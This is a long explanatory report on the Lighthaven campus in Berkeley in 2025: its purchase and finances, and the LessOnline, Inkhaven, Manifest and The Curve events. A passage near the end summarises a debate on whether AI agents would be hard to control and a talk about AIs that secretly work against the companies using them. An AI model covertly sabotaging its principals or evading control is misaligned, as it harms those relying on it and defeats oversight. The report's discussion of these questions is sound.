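# Lighthaven in 2025: LessOnline, Manifest, The Curve, Inkhaven and the campus's finances

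## What Lighthaven is and how Lightcone came to run it

Lighthaven is a campus of about 30,000 square feet in downtown Berkeley, California, on the site of a former hotel, the Rose Garden Inn. It hosts conferences and residential programmes, and provides office space and lodging. Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit led by Oliver Habryka, runs both Lighthaven and the web forum LessWrong. In 2025 the campus hosted LessOnline, a festival for bloggers; Manifest, a festival about forecasting; The Curve, a conference on AI; and Inkhaven, a month-long writing residency. That December, Lightcone asked the public for donations and warned that it expected to shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million. Most of the published figures about Lighthaven come from Lightcone, often from its fundraising posts.

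Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, founded LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. The people who gathered there and on neighbouring blogs became the rationalist community. Many of them came to see AI as a threat to human survival well before the subject was fashionable, and the forum became one of the main public places where AI safety researchers argue about their plans. Eli Rose, a grantmaker at the foundation Open Philanthropy who had worked on several grants to Lightcone, thought the forum had strongly shaped careers in the field. He based this on surveys of about 200 people in 2020 and 350 in 2023, but warned that they were poor at detecting harm, since people whom LessWrong had put off were unlikely to answer them.

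### From a website to a campus

Habryka set out to revive LessWrong in 2017, when the forum was close to dead. His team interviewed its core contributors about once a year, and by around 2020 contributors had begun asking for things that new website features couldn't provide, such as better co-founders or a place to work through an idea at length with other people. During the pandemic, the team saw how much had depended on meeting in person. The pandemic also drove many people out of the Bay Area, where few saw the point of paying $3,500 a month for a studio flat while the region was shut down. Habryka saw a chance to plan the community's physical spaces almost from scratch.

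In 2021 the team held the Sanity and Survival Summit, a retreat for about 80 people. The message announcing it also announced the team's new name, Lightcone Infrastructure. The retreat had no talks. Anyone who wanted to run a session had to write a memo of at least two pages, and the session began with at least ten minutes of silent reading, a practice Habryka took from a book about Amazon. At the end, the team asked the guests whether it should build a campus. Some three years later, Habryka recalled that 75 to 80 per cent would seriously consider changing their lives, including where they lived. He was an organiser of the retreat and had picked the guests partly because he trusted them. They had also just spent a year and a half shut up at home, which he acknowledged would colour their answers.

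The choice of location was not obvious at the time, because many of the guests were considering a move to New York or elsewhere. Within the Bay Area, the team wrote a full prospectus for a site in the Presidio, a federal park in San Francisco that leases out its buildings but does not sell them. Habryka's favourite was Treasure Island, halfway across the bay, which might have satisfied both those who wanted San Francisco and those who wanted the East Bay. Lightcone chose Berkeley because of what he calls network effects, since most of the people it wanted to work with were already nearby and had jobs and relatives keeping them there. It first tried out the idea on a floor of a WeWork in downtown Berkeley, rented on three-month leases. It used these "Lightcone Offices" to test whom to admit and how to run a shared workplace.

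### Buying the Rose Garden Inn

Habryka looked for a permanent site by going through the East Bay on Google Maps property by property, including places that weren't for sale. Eight or nine looked possible. The final two candidates were a former religious school in the hills and the Rose Garden Inn, whose owner turned out to be willing to sell.

The inn's average TripAdvisor rating had dropped from about 3.8 to 2.3 in four years, and Habryka recalls reviews that complained of rats, puddles on the floor and a mattress spring that drew blood. Nobody could tell how much repairs would cost, so Lightcone rented the entire hotel for two months, ran events there, and persuaded the owner to let its contractor start renovating the worst rooms while he still owned them. Habryka doubts that Lightcone could have taken the risk otherwise.

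The inn also had a legal advantage. *Lighthaven DC* (2026), by a self-described bureaucrat who wants to build a similar venue in Washington, notes that the site already had commercial zoning, a hotel licence that came with the purchase, and a history of hosting events. Lightcone therefore needed no zoning variance. On residential land, it would have needed a vote of the Berkeley city council, which the study estimates would have added at least a year and a serious risk of refusal.

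The sale closed on 4 November 2022, according to both Habryka, writing on a forum in 2024, and a court complaint by lawyers for the estate of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose foundation had been one of Lightcone's funders. FTX filed for bankruptcy a week after that date. In a later interview, Habryka instead remembered putting the final signature on the contract on 8 November, when FTX was already falling apart, and deciding not to back out. The two written accounts agree and are probably the better guide to the date.

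Habryka went ahead because a campus can charge the people who use it, whereas a forum like LessWrong depends on donors, since its readers pay nothing and would not tolerate advertisements. Still, he did not expect in 2022 that Lighthaven would cover its costs, and he has since written that funders would never have been willing to take such a gamble without FTX's money in the background.

### The loan and the renovation

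Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian software billionaire who helped create Skype, financed the purchase. He also largely finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant programme that has supported Lightcone for years. According to the FTX estate's complaint, his Singapore company Slimrock Investments lent $20 million, of which $16.5 million was for the price of the hotel and $3.5 million for renovation and repairs. Habryka has separately said that $3.5 million of the mortgage went into renovation. The lender's name had surfaced earlier, when a forum user asked in *Who is Slimrock Investments Pte. Ltd* why the company appeared in Alameda County's property records for the inn. The user inferred that Slimrock had provided the capital from an "assignment of rents", a document that typically secures a loan.

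FTX's foundation played a smaller part, covering a $1 million escrow deposit for the purchase. Habryka says Lightcone never owned the deposit, which the FTX estate later included in its claim for repayment.

The renovation cost well over the $3.5 million. Habryka put the total at $7 to 8 million, near the top of the range he had thought likely, because the builders found far more water damage and mould than he had expected. That includes about $1.2 million for a house next door, which Lightcone bought without a mortgage, so the building work alone cost closer to $6 or 7 million. Beyond the loan, most of the money came from SFF and Open Philanthropy. With the price of the hotel, the total comes to roughly $24 million. A buyer would probably not pay that much. Habryka guessed that most would tear out the improvements, return the place to ordinary hotel use and offer about $15 million, although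 he thought $20 million was a fair value for someone who could run it as a venue for weddings or company events.

For about a year, the Lightcone staff who wrote the code for LessWrong came in each day to manage a construction crew of 15 to 20.

### Who owns the property

Published accounts of the ownership disagree, and much of the confusion comes from Lightcone's legal position in 2022. Lightcone was then a project of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. As its fiscal sponsor, CFAR let Lightcone operate under its charitable status and received money on its behalf. A separate corporation named Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc. existed, but Habryka wrote in 2024 that it had so far done nothing except take a $50 deposit from him.

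CFAR reported in its 2022 tax return that it had acquired the Rose Garden Inn. The FTX estate's lawyers named a different buyer, Lightcone Rose Garden LLC. They sued CFAR, Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc. and Lightcone Rose Garden LLC as separate defendants, according to PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). The news site SFGate also reported the LLC as the owner and took it to be a stand-in for CFAR.

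These versions are consistent if CFAR owned the LLC and the LLC owned the hotel. CFAR's finances would also fit that arrangement. ProPublica's *Center For Applied Rationality* page shows assets of $28 million and liabilities of $23.6 million for 2023, which would make sense if CFAR's books included a $20 million property and the loan against it.

By 2026, according to *Lighthaven DC*, the campus belonged to Lighthaven LLC, which Lightcone owned. Lightcone's accounts for 2025 likewise divide its finances between Lighthaven LLC and the nonprofit. The likeliest explanation is that the company passed from CFAR to Lightcone when Lightcone began to operate as a charity in its own right, and was renamed at some point. A deed or corporate filing would show whether this is right. The transfer may have come later, because Lightcone's 2024 tax return, as Siviq reproduces it, includes a payment of $158,765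 to Lightcone Rose Garden LLC in a list of recipients, where a charity would not normally put a company it wholly owned. The same return lists Habryka as the only voting member of Lightcone's board in 2024. Other members joined in January 2025.

### Buildings and design

The renovated campus had seven buildings and at least 34 bedrooms when Lightcone first opened it for bookings. Bayes House has nine bedrooms, a space for sessions of up to 60 people, and gardens that hold more than 200. The Extension has a second 60-person room and a gym. An outdoor bar is by the Farmhouse, and the ten-bedroom Guesthouse is a block away from the other buildings.

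The ranch where Lightcone held its 2021 retreat strongly influenced the layout. It had five buildings around a large field, and guests talked on the porches or on couches in the middle. Habryka drew from it a principle he calls "privacy with mutual visibility". People at a conference want to talk without being overheard, but they also want to be able to find one another. Closed meeting booths give them privacy but make them harder to find.

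A guest crossing the grass might see two people talking on a porch, too far away to hear but close enough to recognise, and start to walk over. The pair notice when the guest is ten or fifteen metres away. The guest joins them if they turn their faces towards him or wave, and walks on if they stay facing each other, so nobody has to break off a sentence or refuse anyone. This takes perhaps 15 or 20 seconds. Habryka guesses that he walked on about 60 per cent of the time.

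An interviewer objected that this requires reading social cues well, which rationalists are not known for. Habryka said it had seldom been a problem, since posture is easy to read from a distance. The retreat's organisers also used the opening session to act out several answers to a person who asks to join, such as inviting the newcomer to listen in silence for the first 20 minutes. Nobody seems to have measured whether any of this improves conversation, so the evidence is Habryka's own experience and the enthusiasm of guests.

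Lighthaven's buildings stand around a courtyard, closer together than the ranch's, and the design would work much less well in a colder city. Most of Berkeley's rain falls between December and March and frost is rare, so organisers can plan to hold sessions in the gardens for much of the year. Drafting of the Washington study began in a Lighthaven gazebo in February, on a day too warm for a sweater.

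*Lighthaven DC* puts the comfortable limit at about 500 people for a conference and roughly twice that for a party. The tighter constraint is the lack of a big hall, since the largest space, Rat Park, holds about 300 and the biggest sessions at LessOnline and Manifest strain it. From these numbers the study derives a rule of thumb of 30 square feet per guest, assuming that about half of the 30,000 square feet is open to the public. Habryka has instead described the site as 20,000 square feet indoors and another 30,000 outdoors. If he is right, the gardens accommodate more of the guests than the rule suggests, and a planner in a wetter climate should allow more than 30 square feet per guest.

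### The 2025 calendar

Lightcone Infrastructure called 2025 Lighthaven's busiest year to date. Outside organisations ran almost all of the events, a few of them private, while Lightcone supplied the campus and some help with operations. Lightcone organised only two events itself, LessOnline and Inkhaven, and Inkhaven lasted all of November. Manifest and The Curve were outside bookings. The year's largest tenant was MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Its fellows live and work at a venue for weeks at a time, so they fill rooms that a weekend conference leaves empty.

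Much of this pattern was in place by the end of 2024, when Habryka listed the regular users as Manifest, LessOnline, a conference on the study of progress, and MATS, which then came twice a year. He compared these visitors to a river and the people who stay on to its shore. Lightcone gets to know the fellows and conference guests who pass through, and the most promising may end up working at Lighthaven permanently. The permanent group then numbered 15 or 20 researchers, writers and entrepreneurs. Habryka wanted this group to take over more of the campus within a few years, and said he would be rather disappointed if Lighthaven stayed as it was, unless Lightcone found something more important to do.

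## LessOnline and Inkhaven, the two writing events that Lightcone ran itself

LessOnline brought several hundred bloggers and their readers to the campus for a weekend. Inkhaven's 41 writers stayed there for a month, and each had to publish something every day.

### LessOnline

LessOnline ran from Friday 30 May to Sunday 1 June, a week before Manifest. Lightcone bills it as a festival of "writers who are wrong on the internet", and it is meant to bring together people who know one another only from posts and comments. At the first festival, in 2024, Lightcone invited more than 100 writers free of charge and sold over 300 tickets to their readers. Early tickets for 2025 cost $450. The writers who came included Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander, whose blog Astral Codex Ten is among the most widely read in the rationalist community. Others, such as the economist Scott Sumner, came from outside that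 community. Over 600 people attended, compared with the 577 that traders in a prediction market had forecast months earlier.

The theme, "Original Seeing", came from a passage in Robert Pirsig's novel *Zen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* that Yudkowsky had discussed in an essay. In the passage, a student who can think of nothing to write about her town fills pages once her teacher tells her to start with a single brick. The organisers encouraged speakers to use the theme, but expected the weekend to be much like the previous year's, with more people.

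Attendees ran most of the sessions, and any attendee could book a slot on a shared schedule. In an undated invitation to the festival, Ben Pace of Lightcone asked for debates, workshops, stories and "memo sessions" like those at the 2021 retreat. According to an attendee who blogs as nomagicpill, the sessions offered in 2025 included a Q&A with Sumner about the 2008 financial crisis, a fitting for reusable respirators, a talk on choosing embryos by their genes, and a tasting of beers for people who dislike beer.

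In *Guess I'm A Rationalist Now*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he remembered the conversations between sessions better than the sessions, including his own two. At the opening session, the organisers had told everyone to skip as many sessions as possible, partly because the rooms were too small. Crossing the grounds could take him hours, because people would read his name tag and stop him every few feet.

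During the weekend, Aaronson decided to call himself a rationalist after years of keeping his distance. He had once found the community's preoccupation with AI inexplicable, but progress in the field had changed his mind. As a married professor with two children, he had also felt out of place among people in their twenties who lived in group houses. At Lighthaven he found toddlers and a session full of parents who shared his worries, though he found it hard to dance to AI-generated songs about Bayes' theorem without cringing. He had thought the movement was somewhat like a cult with Yudkowsky as its guru, but he saw people argue with Yudkowsky as they would with anyone. His deepest reason for staying away had been fear that colleagues and strangers online would sneer at him, and he had stopped caring. He said that none of his beliefs had changed. Aaronson was a speaker with many old friends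 there, so his account is a poor guide to how a newcomer would fare.

Less famous guests had to work harder to find good conversations. nomagicpill talked to whoever was nearby and regretted it, because politely leaving a dull conversation took five or ten minutes. Searching the attendees' profiles for shared interests would have been more efficient. nomagicpill came away with phone numbers but no lasting friendships. In *Notes from LessOnline 2025*, denovo, a biologist, guessed that 80 per cent of the crowd worked in software and 80 per cent of those on AI, which would be nearly two thirds of everyone there. The mood was grim, and people commonly asked one another how likely AI was to end in catastrophe. When denovo asked Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known AI forecaster, what was most important to work on other than AI, he said prediction markets, because they would help people predict AI better.

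Lightcone Infrastructure collected 360 feedback forms on the 2025 festival, with average ratings of 8.5 out of 10 for the event and 9.1 for the venue. It took the venue rating as a good sign that the campus could hold its biggest crowd yet. Pace's *A Statistical Analysis of Inkhaven* compares the 2025 festival with the 2024 one, which had an average rating of 8.7. The net promoter score, the percentage of people who would enthusiastically recommend an event minus the percentage who would not, fell from 58 to 37. Growth may be part of the reason, since guests had already complained in 2024 of crowding and of trouble finding people to talk to one to one.

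Growth helped LessOnline's finances. The event barely broke even in 2024, after what Lightcone called some basic mistakes. In 2025 it made a profit of between $50,000 and $100,000, or very roughly $80 to $170 per guest, and took about half as much of the core team's time as in 2024. Lightcone gave no breakdown, so it is unclear whether the profit figure accounts for the rent another customer might have paid for the campus that weekend.

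The festival returned on 5–7 June 2026, with tickets at $550, rising to $675 in April. In *LessOnline 2026*, nomagicpill wrote that some guests in 2025 had still resisted the idea that machines would soon match people at most tasks, but that many more accepted it in 2026. The event left nomagicpill with a stronger sense of foreboding than any earlier one had.

### Inkhaven's rule and the case for it

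Pace, who ran Inkhaven, wanted more essayists like Alexander and Yudkowsky. He thought plenty of people had the talent but were not practising, or were practising only what does well on social media. He had also seen fellowships last for months or years while their members published almost nothing, when they could have contributed far more by blogging about their ideas. He didn't expect a great post every day, but he argued that publishing regularly takes a writer through every stage of the work and stops people from deceiving themselves about how good their unfinished essays would be. His model was National Novel Writing Month, whose participants try to write 50,000 words of fiction in November.

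Each resident had to publish at least 500 words before midnight every day from 1 to 30 November. Anyone who missed a day had to leave and, according to Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, got no refund. Nothing else was compulsory. When people asked for a deadline every two or three days, Pace replied that a typical adult types 40 words a minute, so 500 words takes only 12.5 minutes, though one reader objected that typing is not the same as writing.

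Pace chose residents mainly by their past work. About 80 per cent of each decision depended on one question, which asked applicants to link to between one and five of their best pieces. He told LessWrong users that a few comments with 50 karma (the score from other users' votes), or a post or two with 100, would be a good sign. He had aimed for about 30 people and took 41. A commenter from the funding platform Manifund worried that charging fees would favour applicants with money, since most comparable fellowships pay their members. Pace agreed that there was a minor bias of this kind, but thought it healthy for the people who use a service to pay for it.

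### A resident's day

Pace had set up a workroom with adjustable desks and external monitors, but residents mostly wrote in the living room or at the lunch tables. Everyone gathered for announcements at lunch and dinner. Some days there was a talk in the courtyard after lunch, or a visiting writer held office hours on the deck. Most people then wrote into the evening. Ten days in, 24 of the 35 residents who answered a question about their backlog had no finished post in reserve, and about a fifth of all posts went up after 11 p.m. Once they had published, residents could enter a "winners' lounge" with ice cream, alcohol and a video game, and some were still up at one in the morning.

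A contributing writer who also posted daily kept the opposite hours. In *Inkhaven Retrospective*, the writer describes being too exhausted to work by the afternoon in the second week, then learning to finish in the morning and rest afterwards.

More than 20 established writers came to advise, including Alexander, Aaronson and the pseudonymous essayist Gwern. Residents who asked for help could get a lot of it. In *Inkhaven* (2025), a resident recalls Gwern asking for an article on Africa to be made either more rigorous or less. But many residents didn't ask for help. By the tenth day, Gwern had held over ten hours of office hours, and Pace thought most residents hadn't yet attended any. Only 27 had used a form for sending drafts to the visitors. Pace also sorted everyone into feedback circles of five, but about half the residents never went. As an incentive, he opened a second lounge with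 a ball pit to anyone who had shown a draft to an adviser that week.

Pace (2025), in *8 Questions for the Future of Inkhaven*, compared this with Clarion, a six-week fiction workshop where students spend every morning discussing one another's stories, so they can't avoid learning how their work comes across to readers. Pace had promised Inkhaven's residents that only publishing would be mandatory. At the end of the month, he listed the poor use of the visiting writers among his five or so biggest regrets. He had also been too busy to coach the residents assigned to him. One resident put off setting goals until a promised coaching session, which nobody scheduled. He wrote well over half his posts only because he needed something to publish.

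Residents gave the campus mixed reviews. Several complained of cold rooms, and one called Lighthaven an excellent conference venue but an annoying place to live and a poor place to work for a month. One weekend, a conference on AI consciousness rented the site, so Pace took writers to a house in Bodega Bay, up the coast. Many said the trip gave them two weeks' worth of bonding in two days, though some who stayed behind resented losing their rooms.

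### Completion, and what came after

All 41 residents stayed to the end. Two had close calls. One cut a draft of over 1,000 words to about 460 without noticing, and the other submitted the form at exactly midnight. A third deliberately published only about 300 words on the last day as an experiment in breaking the rules, so by Pace's count the group produced 1,229 of the 1,230 posts it owed.

The perfect record is less remarkable given that the residents had chosen a programme known for its deadline, had set aside a month for it, and stood to lose their fees. At least one prospective resident stayed away because Pace would not relax the rule.

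A harder test is whether people kept writing afterwards. Alexander had agreed to advise, but warned on Astral Codex Ten that he had no idea whether the month would create lasting motivation, since blogging brings most people little reward. When Pace advertised the next cohort, he reported that 30 of the 41 had submitted further posts to the group's chat since 2 December, at an average of one a week. That is encouraging, but it covers only the first months, and there is no record of how often the same people had posted before Inkhaven.

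Halfhaven, an online imitation of Inkhaven, was less successful at keeping participants. The goal was to write 30 posts over October and November 2025. Joining was free, and participants' only mentors were each other, in a Discord chat group. The organiser planned to require at least one post every five days, but dropped the rule. About a dozen people joined the first round, fewer joined the second, and one joined the third. The organiser thought the novelty had worn off, and Halfhaven had no fees, selection or shared house to keep people involved.

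### The dispute over daily deadlines

The main objection to the format appeared as soon as Pace announced it. A LessWrong commenter who had tried publishing at speed thought it suited people with a stock of half-formed ideas who needed a push to write them up, but would do little for anyone developing a new idea, because a daily deadline favours whatever a writer can already explain clearly. Another said that a month of forced fiction writing had once put him off writing stories for a long time, and that one article a week now suited him.

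One of Pace's colleagues answered that residents would have the whole day free, so they could read and think for most of it and then spend an hour explaining what they had worked out, as he had done. Pace added that residents could write a short post quickly on some days and use the time saved for a more ambitious essay.

By the second week, Pace had doubts of his own. Five people had rated their satisfaction with what they were doing at 3 out of 10, on a scale where the low end meant they needed a drastic change. Several fiction writers told him they were writing non-fiction because a story took them days. Others were cutting ideas short to publish by midnight. He sketched an alternative called "Weekhaven", in which residents would write one essay of at least 3,500 words each week. This would require as many words as seven daily posts, but leave whole days for research and let writers get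 feedback at several stages. He still thought residents were learning to have an idea and publish it the same day, which he considered a real skill.

At the end of the month, 36 residents rated the format 6.4 out of 10 on average, with a median of 7. Their answers on whether it had turned out better or worse than expected roughly balanced out, though Pace had expected most to say better. They rated the month as a whole higher, at about 8 out of 10. Asked for the best thing about it, 19 named the writing or the pressure to do it, including one who had finally got "a ton of drafts over the finish line", and 16 named the other people.

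The residents' complaints match much of what the objectors had predicted. One resident held back most of his more contentious pieces because he could not treat them carefully enough in a day. The resident who wrote *Inkhaven* thought Pace had been right about the daily rule, but had split long essays over several days, cringing each time, and strongly endorsed Weekhaven. The contributing writer found most of the month's posts worse than usual, and wrote some quick "sacrifice posts" to make time for a few big ones. Pace had suggested this trade, and it worked, though it meant publishing filler. In *I finished Inkhaven*, Lermen found the month stressful most of the time but was still glad to have done it.

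The format seems to make people finish things, as Pace designed it to. But it is a poor way to write anything that needs more than a day, as Pace largely conceded.

### What the karma figures can show

Lightcone argued that the posts were good as well as numerous. Inkhaven authors wrote about 212 of the 748 posts on LessWrong in November. Their posts averaged 50 karma, against 27.8 for the rest, and made up 11 of the month's top 20. Lightcone concluded from this that an Inkhaven post was about twice as likely as any other to reach the top 20.

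Its own numbers give a larger ratio. Of the 212 Inkhaven posts, 11 (5.2 per cent) reached the top 20, compared with 9 of the 536 others (1.7 per cent), so an Inkhaven post was about three times as likely to get there. The lower figure matches the ratio of Inkhaven's share of the top posts (55 per cent) to its share of all posts (28 per cent). That ratio compares Inkhaven posts with the average for the whole month, which includes the Inkhaven posts and is higher because of them.

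Neither ratio is good evidence of the programme's effect on anyone's writing. Pace had told residents that they need not post on LessWrong and that he expected most of their essays to go elsewhere. Even if residents wrote all 212 posts, those were only about a sixth of what they published, and they presumably posted the pieces most likely to please LessWrong's readers. Some residents already had a following there, and Pace had suggested past karma as a sign that someone should apply. Comparing the same writers' scores before, during and after November would be a better test.

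The figures show that Inkhaven supplied LessWrong with many posts that its users liked. But those users never voted on about five in six Inkhaven posts, so the figures can't show that the average one was good.

### What Inkhaven cost

The advertised price was $2,000 for the programme alone, $3,500 with housing and $4,700 with housing and meals. Lightcone says it received $2,000 to $4,000 per resident and that about half of the residents needed financial aid. Sponsors, including WordPress.com, added about $75,000. Lightcone had to pay staff, including five full-time coaches and someone to run operations, and it gave up most of the campus's other business for November.

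Midway through the month, Pace estimated that Inkhaven would lose $50,000 to $100,000. Lightcone later put the net cost at around $50,000, or roughly $1,200 per resident. Most of that was opportunity cost, the income it could have earned by renting the campus to someone else. Lightcone hosted one outside conference during the programme and thought it could otherwise have booked at least a few smaller events. The reported loss therefore depends largely on a guess about missed bookings, and the programme may have nearly covered its direct costs. Pace disliked the idea of charging more or cutting staff, and planned to look for more sponsors and weekend conferences.

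### The 2026 cohorts

The second Inkhaven ran through April 2026, again sponsored by WordPress.com. Slime Mold Time Mold (2026), in *Links for April 2026*, counted about 55 residents and more than 1,500 posts, with only one person failing to publish every day before midnight. After the first cohort, Pace had thought he would probably move the deadline earlier to reduce exhaustion, but it evidently stayed at midnight. henryaj, in *Opinionated advice on doing Inkhaven*, remembers that the organisers expelled one resident for submitting at 12:02 and that another stopped posting and left for personal reasons. The organisers put the expelled resident in stocks, held a mock trial and let him back in.

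Signore Galilei, a member of the first Inkhaven cohort, returned for a week and wrote in *Going Back* (2026) that the second cohort was louder, a bit less rationalist and more inclined to publish at the last minute, with too many posts about Inkhaven itself. The statistician Andrew Gelman, an outsider, read some of the Inkhaven posts. In *Blogging and writing style* (2026), he didn't think all of them would interest a general reader, but he saw no harm in that because people also write to work out what they think.

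Pace was then inclined to stop and move on to new projects. Vishal Prasad, a resident of both cohorts, persuaded Lightcone to hold a third, which he would run from 10 November to 11 December 2026. In *Inkhaven 3*, Prasad rejects the charge that much of the earlier writing was "slop" and points to a list of posts he admired, though he also wants better and more ambitious work. He kept the daily post requirement but planned for 40 residents, about ten fewer than in April, so that he could be more selective. Many members of the second cohort had felt isolated and left without knowing one another well, so he promised daily social events, along with more workshops and group readings.

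## Manifest and The Curve, run at Lighthaven by outside organisations

Manifest took place at Lighthaven from 6 to 8 June, the weekend after LessOnline, and The Curve from 3 to 5 October. Manifund co-hosted both. Anyone could buy a ticket to Manifest, but The Curve's organisers selected its guests.

### Manifest

Manifest's other host, Manifold, runs a prediction market website, where people bet play money on future events. A share in a market pays a fixed sum if the event happens, so a price of 70 per cent of that sum means traders think the event is about 70 per cent likely.

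Manifest's organisers also set up markets on their own guest list, and the event's website invited visitors to bet on whether each of 16 notable guests would come. Fourteen of the markets ended at 100 per cent, including those for the statistician Nate Silver and the economist Robin Hanson. The markets for Michael Lewis, who wrote *The Big Short*, and Luana Lopes Lara, a founder of the prediction market company Kalshi, ended at zero. Because these final prices record who came, judging how well the traders predicted attendance would require the earlier prices.

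Manifest's *Schedule* began with Hanson speaking on whether futarchy could fix culture. Futarchy is his proposal that governments choose policies by using markets to predict their likely results. Other speakers covered political polling, professional gambling, and Kalshi's internal arguments during the 2024 election. Between talks, the programme included a poker tournament, a start-up competition and a "hot seat" involving niacin, a vitamin that makes people flush. The Friday night market and careers fair were free to the public. At earlier night markets, people had traded skills, crafts and the right to choose a baby's middle name.

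Much of the programme was about AI. Scott Alexander's session was called "Forecasting Transformative AI Using The Book Of Revelation". Noam Brown of OpenAI spoke about reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On the last day, Nate Soares, who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone, argued with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch who now runs the AI company Softmax.

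In 2024, the Guardian and some attendees criticised Manifest for hosting speakers whom they linked to scientific racism, including the political writer Richard Hanania. The organisers still listed him in 2025 among the people with "good odds" of coming.

By the next festival, on 12–14 June 2026, the regulars had a different worry. Prediction markets had become big business, largely as a way to bet on sport. In WIRED's report from Lighthaven, *Prediction Market Philosophers Got What They Wanted. They’re Not Happy About It*, Dan Schwarz, who runs the forecasting company FutureSearch, recalled how long people like him had waited for this moment, but he feared that sports contracts were feeding addiction. He thought the markets would have to become much more valuable to society to outweigh such harms. The odds on a match are little help with decisions outside sport, so growth in sports betting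 adds to the harms faster than to the benefits. The subject was awkward for Manifest because the two best-known prediction-market companies, Polymarket and Kalshi, had been among its main sponsors in 2025.

### Who came to The Curve

The first Curve, in 2024, brought 220 people together to discuss AI and helped inspire the Golden Gate Institute for AI, which ran the second with Manifund. In *The Curve 2025*, the institute compared specialists to the blind men in the fable who each feel one part of an elephant, and proposed a tour of the whole subject. Attendance was by invitation or successful application only. The institute planned for 250 guests and ended up with about 350.

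Several guests worked at leading AI companies, including Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Joshua Achiam, then head of mission alignment at OpenAI. Others had worked on AI policy in the Biden and Trump White Houses. Sam Liccardo, a congressman from the San Francisco Peninsula, gave an interview on stage, and Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, spoke about AI in schools. Journalists and writers also attended, including the fiction writer Ted Chiang. Eli Pariser, in *What I Saw Around The Curve*, put the average age in the mid-thirties and found the mood friendly and "slightly doomy". Many sessions took place in rooms the size of a living room. Some were under the Chatham House rule, which lets listeners repeat what they hear but not say who said it, so several of the weekend's most striking claims are unattributed.

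The institute looked for people who already expected AI to transform the world, which helps explain the votes on a pin board where guests rated how important AI would be. On its scale, 8 meant as important as electricity or the internet, 9 as fire or agriculture, and 10 as the rise of the human species. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Bending The Curve* (2025) that most of the dozens of pins were at about 10 and only one was as low as 8. The person who had set up the board then explained in a comment that the pin at 8 was a dummy, placed to encourage people to vote.

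### How fast AI would improve

Most people at the conference expected progress to speed up but argued about how much. A senior official from an AI company said that models already wrote 90 per cent of the code at one leading laboratory. Another participant told Pariser that this was a poor guide to the rest of the economy, because the laboratories' tasks are unusually well specified and their staff know best how to adapt the models to those tasks.

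The larger dispute was over whether AI would soon take over AI research. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, AI first replaces the engineers who test research ideas and then the scientists who think of them. Each generation of models helps build a better one, and progress becomes explosive. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, noticed that many people took this sequence for granted and debated only when it would happen.

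Lambert disagreed in *Thoughts on The Curve*, published on Interconnects. He thought AI could replace research engineers within three to seven years, but did not expect it to fully automate researchers within five to ten. He argued that to replace someone completely, an AI has to do better than that person working with AI, which is much harder than doing most of the job. Frontier research also depends on rare insights and on persuading colleagues to back them. Each new system needs more tools, computing power and supporting software, so the work gets harder as the models improve.

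Over dinner, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research summed up Lambert's view as a forecast of steady progress, in which better tools only offset the difficulty of scaling up computing power. Lambert thought this left out how complexity slows progress. A reader of his newsletter replied that if AI is especially good at tedious engineering work, it should handle complexity well, and progress would then be limited by ideas and computing power. This answers Lambert's point about complexity but not his other points.

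Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued that AI might stay "jagged", or very good at some tasks and poor at others that seem no harder. It is easy to check whether a program runs, but many other kinds of work are hard to check. Some jobs depend on background knowledge that is hard to give a chatbot, some involve opponents who adapt, and some need a body; her example was choosing a venue for an event. Mowshowitz agreed that such gaps could buy society time, but doubted that AI would stay below human level in important areas for as long as people might hope.

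### Whether AI is a normal technology

Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that people and institutions will adopt AI slowly, as they did earlier inventions. He and Kokotajlo spent three hours working out where they agreed. Both thought the size of coding tasks AI could do alone might quadruple within a year, and that 2026 revenue might reach $60–70 billion. Both also saw a wide gap between laboratory progress and real-world use. They disagreed about self-improvement, which Kapoor's side thought was a long way off, if it ever came. Pariser concluded that people often misread the "normal technology" camp, which expects much faster change than most of the public does.

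After the conference, the journalist Timothy Lee argued in his newsletter, Understanding AI, that adoption of AI will be slow. He compared AI to electric motors, which went on sale in the 1880s but did not become common in factories until the 1920s. A steam-powered factory drove every machine from one shaft, and owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned the building around small motors at each workstation. Lee expects companies to need years of similar reorganisation before AI pays off, and thinks the whole economy may need decades.

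Lee applied the argument to a statistic cited in a newspaper article by Gary Marcus, an AI sceptic who appeared on a panel with him at The Curve. An MIT study had found that 95 per cent of companies' AI trials brought little or no return. Lee pointed out that this figure was for custom-built tools, and that trials of general models such as ChatGPT led to successful use 40 per cent of the time. He took the result as a sign that companies were still learning, which doesn't fit the view that AI is useless or the view that it will soon replace workers outright.

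Slow adoption can also end abruptly. Mike Kubzansky of the philanthropic organisation Omidyar Network told the conference that the often-cited growth in bank teller jobs after cash machines arrived lasted only until about 2008, when mobile banking spread and the number of tellers collapsed.

Mowshowitz was less patient with the sceptics, complaining that sessions on jobs, privacy and democracy were based on the unstated assumption that AI would stop improving not far from its present level. He also said that spending on data centres alone had already added more to economic growth than the 0.5 or 1 per cent a year that some economists forecast from AI. This is a fair criticism of those forecasts, but it doesn't answer Lee, because spending on data centres counts towards GDP whether or not the AI in them makes anyone more productive.

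In another session, Lee debated Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, on whether AI agents would be hard to control. Lee argued that intelligence alone would not let an AI take over a chaotic world, especially with other capable AIs watching for trouble. Pariser found this compelling. Mowshowitz missed the debate but had expected it to be one-sided in Shlegeris's favour. He heard Shlegeris speak separately about AIs that secretly work against the companies using them, and came away thinking that a company relying on such an AI for important work would lose if the AI was smarter than its staff.

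Attendees' impressions of how soon others expected human-level AI depended on where they spent their time. Lambert, who went from one debate about timelines to the next, wrote that everyone was convinced it was coming soon. Mowshowitz, who avoided those debates, met many people who talked as if it was not coming soon.

### Achiam on the coming century

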